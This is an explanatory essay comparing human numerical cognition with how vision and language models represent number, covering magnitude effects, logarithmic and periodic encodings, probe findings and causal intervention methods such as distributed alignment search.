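When adults choose the larger of two numbers, their response times show three effects. The distance effect is that people answer faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 take less time than 1 and 2. The size effect is that, at the same distance, people answer faster when the numbers are small, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9. The ratio effect combines these. People answer faster when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller is higher, so they are slowest with 8 and 9 (a ratio of 1.125), faster with 1 and 2 (a ratio of 2) and fastest with 1 and 9 (a ratio of 9). Wang and Varma (2026) note in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* that all three effects appear with digits, number words and dots, and sharpen as children get older.

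The usual explanation is that people place both numbers on a mental number line and judge which is further along. The size effect suggests that this line is compressed, with large numbers closer together than small ones. If each number n sits at the position log n, the distance between two numbers a and b is

log a − log b = log(a ÷ b)

which depends only on their ratio. With natural logarithms, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart, and 1 and 9 are 2.20 apart. The approximate number system depends on ratios in the same way.

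Some psychologists doubt that people use such a line for digits. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, propose that people store written numbers in a web of associations, much as they store words. People encounter small numbers more often in daily life, and the extra practice could produce the size effect without any compression. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* describes experiments in which people learned new symbols for numbers. Varying how often each symbol appeared changed the size effect but had little influence on the distance effect. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, suggest that the distance effect for digits could come from how strongly people associate each number with "small" or "large".

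The number line explains comparisons of dots better than comparisons of digits. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, found that people's size and distance effects for dots were correlated, as expected if both had a single source. The same three effects may therefore have one cause when people compare dots and another when they compare digits, so it is risky to infer a cause when a network shows them.

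### A vision network over 90 epochs

Wang and Varma tested whether the effects would emerge in a network never trained on number. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to name the objects in 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet. They trained it for 90 epochs, or passes through all the photographs, and saved a copy after each one. They then showed each copy pictures of one to nine items and recorded the 2,048 numbers it computed just before its final answer. In some sets of pictures, the total black area was constant, so the network couldn't use area as a substitute for number.

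The network takes the same time to process every picture, so the researchers needed a substitute for response time. They assumed that the more similar these lists are for two numbers, the longer a person would take to compare the numbers. Such assumptions are a weak point in this kind of research. Shah and Varma (2025) warn that what researchers measure in a model is often only distantly related to what psychologists measure in people (*The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*).

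The table shows how strong each effect was at four points in training. The distance and size figures are correlation strengths, and the ratio figure is the share of variation that a curve based on ratio explains. For all three, 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Effect | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Size | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
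| Ratio | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The distance and ratio effects became strong, mostly within the first ten epochs, but they were weaker for the most varied pictures, such as clip art. The size effect, which is the main sign of compression, stayed weak throughout. The strong ratio effect can't replace it as evidence, because among the numbers from 1 to 9, pairs with a large ratio also tend to be far apart.

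Wang and Varma conclude that visual experience may be enough to produce a mental number line, so there is less need to assume people are born with one. They call the network's progress developmental alignment, meaning that its abilities improve with training as children's do with age. For number, they tested this by checking whether the effects grew along a power curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, as many human learning curves do. However, they didn't compare the network with measurements from children, and many other kinds of learning would fit such a curve.

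Human data did exist for geometry, from 400 people aged 6 to 51. Each of 43 puzzles showed six images, and the task was to find the one that lacked a property the other five shared, such as containing a circle. People improved with age in all seven classes of puzzle. The network improved in four (Euclidean geometry, geometrical figures, metric properties and topology) but was less accurate than people even on those. It hardly improved on symmetrical figures, geometric transformations or chiral figures (shapes that differ from their mirror images).

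This result shows which classes improve but doesn't establish whether the network acquired the concepts in the same order as children. An earlier study suggests a parallel, since it found that children aged three to six were sensitive to all eight Euclidean concepts and to none of the eight transformations. Unlike the network, though, people later learn the transformations.

Wang and Varma suggest that naming objects may be too narrow a task to teach these concepts. A more specific explanation for the chiral figures is that the training program flipped photographs from left to right at random and required the same answer either way, which rewards a network for ignoring the difference between a shape and its mirror image.

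To compare the network's learning curve with the human one, Wang and Varma counted two epochs as one year, because they had 90 epochs and an age range of 45 years. With this conversion, the network's overall accuracy on the puzzles had a correlation of 0.50 with people's. But the conversion rate depends only on the length of training and the age range, so if they had trained the network for 180 epochs, a year would have equaled four epochs.

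The conversion also assumes that people learn as much between the ages of 40 and 41 as between six and seven, and that two epochs of training bring a network to the level of a six-year-old. The distance effect was nearly at full strength by the tenth epoch, which would correspond to about age ten, yet babies of six months can already tell 8 dots from 16. The training program also cut the size of its adjustments to the weights by a factor of ten every 30 epochs, so a change in the network's progress at age 20 or 35 on the converted scale could simply reflect this schedule.

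Two rising curves will usually correlate, however researchers convert training epochs into years of age. The order in which abilities appear would be a better test, because comparing it doesn't require that conversion.

### Testing the theory on children

If networks like these learn number as children do, their behavior should also predict something new about children. Long and Odic tested such a prediction in *Testing the Emergentist Theory of Number Perception Development*. According to the emergentist theory, the sense of number is a by-product of how the brain learns to compress what it sees. The networks behind the theory learn to recreate pictures from a shorter internal summary, and some of their units come to respond to number without being taught to. These networks estimate number best in pictures that resemble their training data. The theory therefore predicts that children will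 do best with displays that resemble natural scenes.

Long and Odic tested 116 children aged five to eight. Each display showed 7 to 32 white rectangles for half a second, too briefly to count them, and the children then said how many "bricks" they had seen. Half of the displays were made from photographs by replacing each object with a rectangle, which kept the natural positions and sizes. In the other half, the positions were random and the total area was unrelated to the number of rectangles. Long and Odic showed some children small sets much more often than large ones, as in everyday scenes, and showed others every number about equally often.

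Long and Odic scored accuracy so that 1 meant the children's estimates matched the true numbers. The average score was between 0.63 and 0.71 in all four combinations, with no reliable difference between them and no change with age. The youngest children did worse if they started with the natural displays. Estimates were slightly more consistent when small sets were more common, as the theory predicts, but this difference disappeared when the researchers included the children they had excluded for erratic or inattentive answers.

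The displays were white rectangles on a black screen, natural only in their layout. Earlier studies used real photographs and also found no advantage for adults or children, so a supporter of the theory can't easily blame the artificial displays. The supporter could instead argue that a five-year-old has seen so much of the world that any display is easy, but this is less convincing because the networks keep their advantage with natural pictures even when they are fully trained.

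The result counts against these networks as models of children's number sense. It applies less directly to ResNet-50, which was trained to name objects rather than recreate pictures. Newborns can already tell 4 from 12 after almost no visual experience, which is a problem for both kinds of network as models.

### Values and strings

Language models learn about quantity from written numbers, yet they show similar effects. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) found the distance, size and ratio effects in several models' representations of digits and number words. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether the effects depend on what a sentence is about. The distance and ratio effects appeared whether the sentence was about a number of apples, a sum or the number after two. The size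 effect was again less stable. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, it appeared in sentences about the next number but not in sentences about the previous one.

A written number is a string of digits as well as a quantity. The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or a telephone number, and a model has to learn both uses from the same text. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied this with a method psychologists use to map people's concepts. They asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method took a million questions per model and doesn't require access to a model's hidden states.

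They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. The numerical distance between x and y is

d = 1 − e^(−|log x − log y|)

which, apart from a small correction for zero, equals one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The string distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Going from 785 to 791 takes two replacements but is a numerical distance of only 0.008. Going from 785 to 685 takes one replacement but is a numerical distance of 0.13. So 791 is closer to 785 in value, and 685 is closer in spelling.

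Averaged over the six models, the two distances together explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Value alone explained 61 per cent and spelling alone 21 per cent. The two separate figures add up to more than 73 because numbers with similar spellings often have similar values.

The word "similar" is ambiguous, since 685 and 785 are similar in spelling. Marjieh and colleagues therefore repeated the questions with each number inside "int( )", which marks a whole number in code. Spelling alone still explained 16 per cent of the ratings, and 31 per cent when they used "str( )", which marks a string of characters. When they wrote the numbers in base 4, which is rare in ordinary text, spelling explained more of Llama-3.1-70b's ratings than value did, whereas value had explained far more in base 10. These results suggest that the models' grasp of value depends on how familiar the notation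 is.

In a more practical test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required chemical concentration of 785. Llama-3.1-8b chose wrongly in 37 per cent of such problems, and in 47 per cent when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o's error rates were only 0.02 and 0.41 per cent, although spelling had explained 36 per cent of its similarity ratings. A model whose similarity ratings mix value and spelling can therefore still separate the two when the task makes clear which one matters. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are not a guide to those of current models.

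### Logarithmic or linear

Researchers have also looked for a number line directly in the hidden states, and they seem to disagree about its scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reported a compressed, roughly logarithmic line. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) appears from its title to have found a linear one.

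Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used methods from the study of perception to test whether models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the amount, which is what a logarithmic scale would produce. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and measured how far apart the models' hidden states were for each of the 325 possible pairs. These distances should follow the differences between the numbers if the scale is linear, or the differences between their logarithms if it is logarithmic.

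The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear scale at all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli examined in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At the best layers in Llama, its correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. The logarithmic scale also fitted better for lengths and periods of time, and for numbers in a third model.

Cacioli argues that both sides are right. A logarithmic curve is smooth, so any short stretch of it is nearly straight. The steps from 100 to 101 and from 101 to 102, for example, are almost equal. A linear probe can therefore recover the numbers even though distances across the whole range look logarithmic.

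There is a simpler explanation, because the probes of Zhu and colleagues didn't predict the number itself. They predicted its logarithm:

log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

Here x is the number, and the right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe. "Linear" describes only that side, because the scale on the left is logarithmic. Zhu and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale for practical reasons, since their numbers had two to ten digits. They also found that a more complex probe did no better. Their success therefore fits Cacioli's result, and most of the dispute comes from using the word "linear" in two senses.

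The findings of AlQuabeh and colleagues are harder to reduce to a single scale. Along the direction in which the hidden states varied most, the spacing between numbers ranged from more compressed than a logarithm in some models to less compressed in others. The compression was weaker or absent when they used the numbers themselves to find a matching direction. A hidden state contains thousands of values, so different directions through it can carry different scales, and the measured scale depends partly on how researchers choose the direction.

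They also tried random strings of letters, as a check on the effect of length. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, these strings formed a line almost as orderly as the numbers did, with nearly the same compression, although the line accounted for less of the variation in the hidden states. Length is a serious rival explanation because the number of digits in n is

digits(n) = ⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is a logarithmic scale in coarse steps. A model that kept track only of how long a number is would already seem to have a rough logarithmic number line.

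Cacioli estimated that the logarithm of a number accounts for between 55 and 63 per cent of the variation in the distances, and its length for 8 to 15 per cent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) also found an effect of length, using numbers close to 10 and 100. In all six models tested, adding a fixed extra distance between numbers of different lengths fitted the distances better than a smooth logarithmic line alone. The improvement was small at 10, much larger at 100, and absent at 15, where the length doesn't change. People's response times also jump when two numbers fall in different tens, so written form affects human comparisons too.

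A model can have an orderly number line and still fail to compare numbers. In Cacioli's study of Weber's law, Mistral was right only half the time when it had to pick the larger of two numbers, such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. The format of the question may have caused this failure. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report that models including an earlier version of Mistral compared numbers perfectly as long as both were in the same notation.

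### Where the curve comes from

The logarithmic scale may come from the text itself. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers up to 1,000 in a large collection of web pages, and found that their frequency fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.77. The number 10 is then about six times as common as 100. A theory from neuroscience called efficient coding predicts that a system with limited capacity will represent common values more finely than rare ones. Suppose the frequency of n is exactly proportional to 1/n, and the gap between n and n + 1 on the number line is proportional to that frequency. The position of n is then proportional to

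1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

and this sum grows approximately as log n. A learner could arrive at a compressed line in this way without a body, a visual system or an inborn sense of quantity.

Cacioli points out that this evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the frequencies. Researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often each number appears. If a copy trained on text where 900 appears as often as 9 developed an evenly spaced number line, the frequencies would be the cause of the spacing.

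Something similar may be true of people. In the experiments with new symbols, the size effect depended on how often people had seen each symbol. If people and language models both have a size effect because small numbers are common, the similarity comes from the numbers they have encountered and doesn't show that they learn by the same mechanism.

Even an exact match with the human curve would not show that a network has the integer concept. On a logarithmic line, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, while 100 and 101 are 0.01 apart. The successor function adds one in both cases, but the line does not represent the two steps as the same.

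The probes of Yuchi and colleagues could only roughly estimate numbers from models' hidden states. For Mistral, a typical estimate was wrong by 19 per cent in text from scientific papers. Estimates were much better in simple test questions, but still too noisy to pick the larger of two numbers that differed by less than about 15 per cent. Since the same models could compare 570 and 580 without error, they probably use more exact information for such questions, such as the digits or periodic features (which repeat at fixed intervals).

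The robot experiment by Shangguan and colleagues produced both patterns on the same task. The networks that received only visual input improved in a way that resembled the approximate number system. The network that received its pictures step by step mastered one number at a time, though it may simply have counted the steps.

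## What probes find in language models' representations of number

Probes have found codes for number in language models that are more precise than a logarithmic number line. Many are periodic, repeating at fixed intervals as the digits of written numbers do.

### Numbers on a circle

Picture a clock face with ten positions, marked 0 to 9. Each step in counting moves the hand one position, so 3, 13 and 23 all land on the same mark. On a circle with T positions, a number n has the coordinates

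(cos(2πn ÷ T), sin(2πn ÷ T))

where T is the period. A circle with a period of 10 gives a number's last digit, and one with a period of 2 separates odd from even.

A circle of 100 positions could in principle identify every number from 0 to 99, but neighbours on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would turn 37 into 36 or 38. The same error on the circle of ten would not change the last digit, because neighbours there are 36 degrees apart. If the large circle narrows the number to between 33 and 41, and the small one gives a last digit of 7, the number must be 37.

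Circles also suit addition, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle of ten, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Together they make 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180. The number at 180 degrees is 5, so 7 + 8 ends in 5. Because 15 and 5 have the same position on this circle, a network also needs a larger circle or a line to tell them apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report this kind of system in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximated the hidden state for each number from 0 to 99 with a line and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. With a period of 10, it is like a spiral staircase on which 13 is directly above 3 and 23 directly above 13. They propose that GPT-J copies the helices of the two numbers to the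 last token, rotates them in a few later layers to form the helix of the sum, and converts that into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark support the proposal with interventions. It resembles what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combined a rough estimate of 36 + 59 with the exact last digit of the sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark partly chose the form of the helix themselves, and they included the period of 100 in part because people write numbers in base ten. When they looked at numbers up to 360, the line in GPT-J also had a sharp break at 100, where numerals gain a third digit.

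### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes in addition. A model that gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its mistakes had a single wrong digit, often not the last one.

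The same model compared pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed. These errors show no distance effect, which would have made them rarest when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

Levy and Geva then trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes for the base 5 digits of the same numbers were right for 67 and 72 per cent, and probes for the other small bases were right for no more than 16 per cent. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

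The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999. The token for 375 doesn't show that the middle digit is 7, so Llama must have learned this from how people use the numbers.

Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately protects a calculation from noise. If the network stores 120 as one quantity, an error of 1 per cent turns it into 121, but an error of 1 per cent in each digit changes none of them. This explains why such a code would be useful, but not how training produces it. A hidden state can hold both this code and the logarithmic line, as the mixed similarity ratings of Marjieh and colleagues suggest.

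The hidden state at the end of a longer number holds only part of it. Llama splits 123456789 into three tokens of three digits each. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden state at the last token of such numbers in a small Llama model. They could recover the token just before it with 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly in numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five places back. The network can still use the earlier tokens directly.

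### The same periods in different models

Štefánik and colleagues also compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4. They broke the embeddings down into waves of different periods and ranked the waves by strength. The same 63 waves ranked highest in all eight models, while the embeddings of random pieces of words showed no such agreement. The perfect match is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose 63 as the length of the longest list on which all the models agreed. The contrast with random pieces of words depends less on that choice.

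They then built a probe entirely out of waves and let it learn their periods. In sentences about everyday subjects such as cooking and medicine, its accuracy on numbers it had not been trained on was usually more than 90 per cent, except in the first and last layers. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences. All the models had learned mainly from English. Chinese and Japanese group large numbers by ten thousands, and nobody knows yet whether a model trained mainly on those languages would have the same waves.

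### Spikes and readable digits

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that a repeating wave in a network's embeddings is not reliable evidence that the network represents last digits. They measured the embeddings of single-token numbers, usually 0 to 999, in two ways. The first was a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each period. A period that stands out from its neighbours forms a spike. The second was a linear probe trained to sort the numbers by n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T. When T is 10, the remainder is the last digit.

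Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent designs such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that compute one fixed embedding for each word. They also appeared without a neural network, in a tally of how often each number occurs in the training text. The spikes probably arise because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 51 or 97.

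To compare probes fairly, Fu and colleagues corrected their accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 per cent means that the probe did no better than chance, and 100 per cent means that it got every number right. For last digits, a κ of 85 per cent means that it got about 87 per cent of numbers right. The table compares the raw tally with three networks of broadly similar size, all trained on the same ten billion tokens of web text.

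| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for odd or even | κ for last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent network) | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency of each number | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's wave at period 10 was actually stronger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an example in which each embedding is a single value:

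e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is how many whole times T goes into n. If T is 5 and the numbers run from 0 to 24, then 17 has r = 2 and m = 3. We can keep A at 10 and try two values of B.

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1, remainder 2 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| B = 1, remainder 3 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 32 |
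| B = 100, remainder 2 | 20 | 120 | 220 | 320 | 420 | 220 |
| B = 100, remainder 3 | 30 | 130 | 230 | 330 | 430 | 230 |

The strength of the wave at period 5 depends only on how far apart the averages are, which is 10 in both cases, so the wave is equally strong. When B is 1, all the numbers with remainder 2 lie between 20 and 24, and a probe can separate them from the rest. When B is 100, the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the line. A linear probe can only cut this line into five stretches and assign a single remainder to each, so it can classify at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly. With a thousand numbers, it could classify at most 20.4 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

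Something similar happens in the LSTM, whose embeddings each contain 1,024 values. Embeddings of numbers with different last digits differ mainly in directions where those of numbers with the *same* last digit also differ a lot. Reducing the network from twelve layers to four made no difference. But when Fu and colleagues added connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, as transformers have, κ rose to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit, so the recurrent design was not the only obstacle.

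"Unreadable" here means only that a linear probe can't find the classes. In the example with B = 100, ignoring the hundreds is enough to recover the remainder, and a later layer of a network might do the equivalent. The transformer's scores also depend heavily on the probe. Its κ for remainders after division by 5 was only 64, lower than for last digits, although a number's last digit determines that remainder. A probe for remainders of 3 has to pick out numbers ending in 3 and in 8 together, which is probably harder than finding either group alone.

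### What makes the digits readable

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer the same and altered its training text. Every version below produced almost identical spikes.

| Change to the training text | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens in view | 72 |
| Only one number in view | 45 |
| Only two tokens in view | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
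| Each number replaced by a random one | Chance |

The random replacements had the same overall frequencies as the original numbers, so frequency alone is enough to produce spikes. For last digits to be readable, the network needs training text in which numbers appear with the words and other numbers that normally surround them. Swapping numbers between documents preserved realistic runs of numbers but cut their links to the text, and readability fell by about two thirds, so no single source of information explains the whole effect.

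Networks can also reach readable digits by practising addition. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on nothing but sums of numbers up to nine digits long, which they split into tokens of three digits. Each token of the answer is then

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

If two tokens are 700 and 600, for example, the answer token is 300 and a 1 carries over. This wrapping round favours circular codes, and probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped round. The networks' codes then varied with their starting weights and the method of adjusting those weights, and probes stayed near chance.

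The base of the numerals determines which periods emerge. Probes recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 from networks trained on addition in base 15, but recovered none from networks trained in base 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a network can work out a digit from two smaller, independent problems. If a number is odd and leaves 3 after division by 5, its last decimal digit must be 3. Sixteen has no such split because its only prime factor is 2. The evidence for this explanation comes from only three bases. An easy further test would be to train networks in base 14, which should work like base 10, and in base 9, which should fail like base 16.

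It is less certain whether readable digits help a model learn arithmetic. The transformer trained on ordinary text later learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. But replacing the numbers at random removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the advantage may not come from readable digits.

### Base ten and the child's numbers

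The successor function and Hume's principle hold in any notation, and neither gives ten a special place. Features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 therefore reflect how people write numbers at least as much as the numbers themselves. These features also have no obvious counterpart in how children first learn number. The words "one", "two" and "three" contain no repeating pattern, and children learn them long before they count high enough to meet one. The closest parallel comes later, when children learn the repeating decades, from which Barner thinks they learn that counting can continue.

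A circle of ten alone would be a poor integer concept, since it is the looping number system that Rips and colleagues described. But some models encode more than a number's final digits. The last digit carries no information about the remainder after division by 3 or 7, and probes of GPT-2 did no better than chance on those remainders. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, κ was 99 for division by 3 and 84 for division by 7. Perhaps large enough networks learn this from text about multiples and divisibility. These results cover numbers up to 999. Fu and colleagues probed the hidden states of seven smaller models on numbers up to 999,999, and performance on remainders after division by 7, which depend on every digit, stayed at chance.

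The transformer trained on ordinary text also differed from children in how it developed. Its spikes and readable digits grew together smoothly during training, with nothing like the change psychologists see when a three-knower starts to use counting.

### Months, chords and brackets

Language models arrange other ordered concepts in regular shapes too. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why months form a circle and years a gently rippled curve. They assume that how often two words of a set occur near each other depends on their distance in the calendar and on how common each word is:

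P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

From the premise that July relates to August as March does to April, the researchers derive that the best embeddings are waves. The strongest waves trace a circle for months, which repeat in a cycle, and an open curve for years, which don't. Weaker waves add ripples. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched the prediction, as did the hidden states of a language model.

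The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the seasons, and each month's links to those words are enough to place it on the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from how chords occur together. A circle suits the months because the calendar repeats, but numbers never repeat, so their circle of ten comes from decimal notation.

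A network can also learn an order from comparisons between neighbours alone. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers on such comparisons among 10 to 20 items with a hidden order. The embeddings lined up in that order, and the networks could then compare distant items, with more confidence the further apart they were. Children and many animals show the same pattern on this kind of task. But the networks lost some of the ability with further training, and Singh analysed the copies that did best on distant pairs. A line of ranks also has no unit, so it is still far from the successor function.

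Singh then looked at digits, months and words for size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each set was ordered to some degree, but along directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the model had no single direction for "later in the sequence". The model's representation of 0 lay far from those of 1 to 9. Singh suggests this is because people use zero differently, which is reminiscent of children's doubts about whether zero is a number.

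Networks represent concepts most clearly along a line when they can read those concepts directly from the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a smooth curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models. The average hidden states for a table's columns and for bracket nesting depth fell almost entirely along one direction, but those for the size of a number, measured in powers of ten, spanned four or five directions and followed no clear order.

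That seems to contradict earlier studies, which found orderly logarithmic lines. The difference may come from the texts used. Cacioli, for example, put numbers into short fixed sentences, whereas Bassi and Tomar took them from web pages, where a number may be a price, a date or part of an address.

These shapes may appear when models are probed on one kind of prompt and be absent on another. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a prompt with a new rule for how the days of the week relate to one another. In the larger models, the hidden states matched the new rule and showed almost no trace of the usual weekly circle.

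### Numbers that models encode but don't state

Probes can often recover the correct answer from a model that gives the wrong one. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but probes read the correct choice from their hidden states 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Two of the models almost always chose whichever number came second. Training on such questions quickly closed most of the gap between the models' answers and the probes', raising the models' average score from 57 to 92 per cent.

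In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in counting. They asked seven open models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 common words. Qwen2.5-32B was right about every ten-word list but only 5 per cent of eleven-word lists, for which it tended to answer 12. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true length 85 to 96 per cent of the time across the seven models.

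Other studies from 2026 report the same gap for different material. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probes could read how often a letter occurs in a word whether or not the model answered correctly. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the wrong answer took over only in the last 15 per cent or so of the layers. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* finds correct counts of objects in pictures in layers well before those that determine the answer. *RepProbe* reports that, for small numbers of repeated actions in videos, a probe came within one of the true count more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 54 and 58 per cent for the two models' own answers.

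These models differ from children who can point to a set of four before they can hand over four objects, because a child who points gives her own answer, whereas researchers train a probe on the correct counts. The probe may also detect something other than a count. Common words are mostly single tokens, so the length of a list nearly determines the position in the text where the model answers the question, and a probe could predict the number from that position.

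The models also differ from Emma, who does no better when her father tells her to count. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of the models list the items before answering, accuracy rose to at least 97 per cent. These models had a working procedure for counting but didn't apply it unless prompted to.

The probes give little evidence of a general rule behind the count. A probe trained on lists of three to ten words gave estimates just under ten for every list of eleven to fifteen. Probes trained on every length except one usually got the missing length right. The signal they read therefore supports interpolation between familiar counts, but not the step to the next number that the successor function requires.

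Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested how far 205 models, including leading commercial systems, could count identical items. For each model, they found the length beyond which it no longer usually gave exact answers. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't change the typical result. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Fifty letters separated by commas match fifty separated by section signs one to one, so this model's answers were inconsistent with Hume's principle.

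Dai and Fan could read the count from hidden states at every depth they probed in six open models. But when they shifted the final token's hidden state along their probe's direction to match a different count, the models' answers almost always stayed the same.

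## What interventions show about how models use number

When Dai and Fan moved a model's final hidden state along the direction their probe had found, its answers almost never changed. This result is hard to interpret because a probe finds whatever best predicts the count, and the model may get the count from somewhere else. Distributed alignment search avoids this problem by choosing directions for their effect on the model's answers.

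### Swapping one answer for another

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method. Suppose a model answers 52 to "17 + 35" and, in a separate run, 71 to "48 + 23". To find where the first run holds its result, researchers take these steps:

1. They record the hidden state at the same layer and position in both runs.
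2. They pick a small number of directions in the space of hidden states. Together these directions span a subspace, and every hidden state has one coordinate along each of them.
3. In the first run, they replace the coordinates along those directions with the ones from the second run, and leave the rest of the hidden state alone.
4. They let the model finish. If the subspace holds the result, the model should now answer 71 to "17 + 35".
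5. The directions start out more or less random, so at first the swap does little. A training program adjusts them over many pairs of sums to make the second run's answer more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

In symbols, if h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states and the columns of R are the chosen directions, the edited state is

h₁′ = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The researchers then test the swap on pairs of sums they did not use in the search. The share of swaps that produce the second run's answer is called the swap accuracy, or technically the interchange intervention accuracy.

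The search is necessary because networks often spread one quantity over several units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that determines whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its two hidden units compute 0.94a − 0.34b and 0.34a + 0.94b, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1, and we swap in the value of a from a run where both are 1. Copying only the first unit's value from that run raises the sum to 1.54, so the network still outputs "no". Moving both units along the direction that represents a raises the sum to 1.88, so the output changes to "yes".

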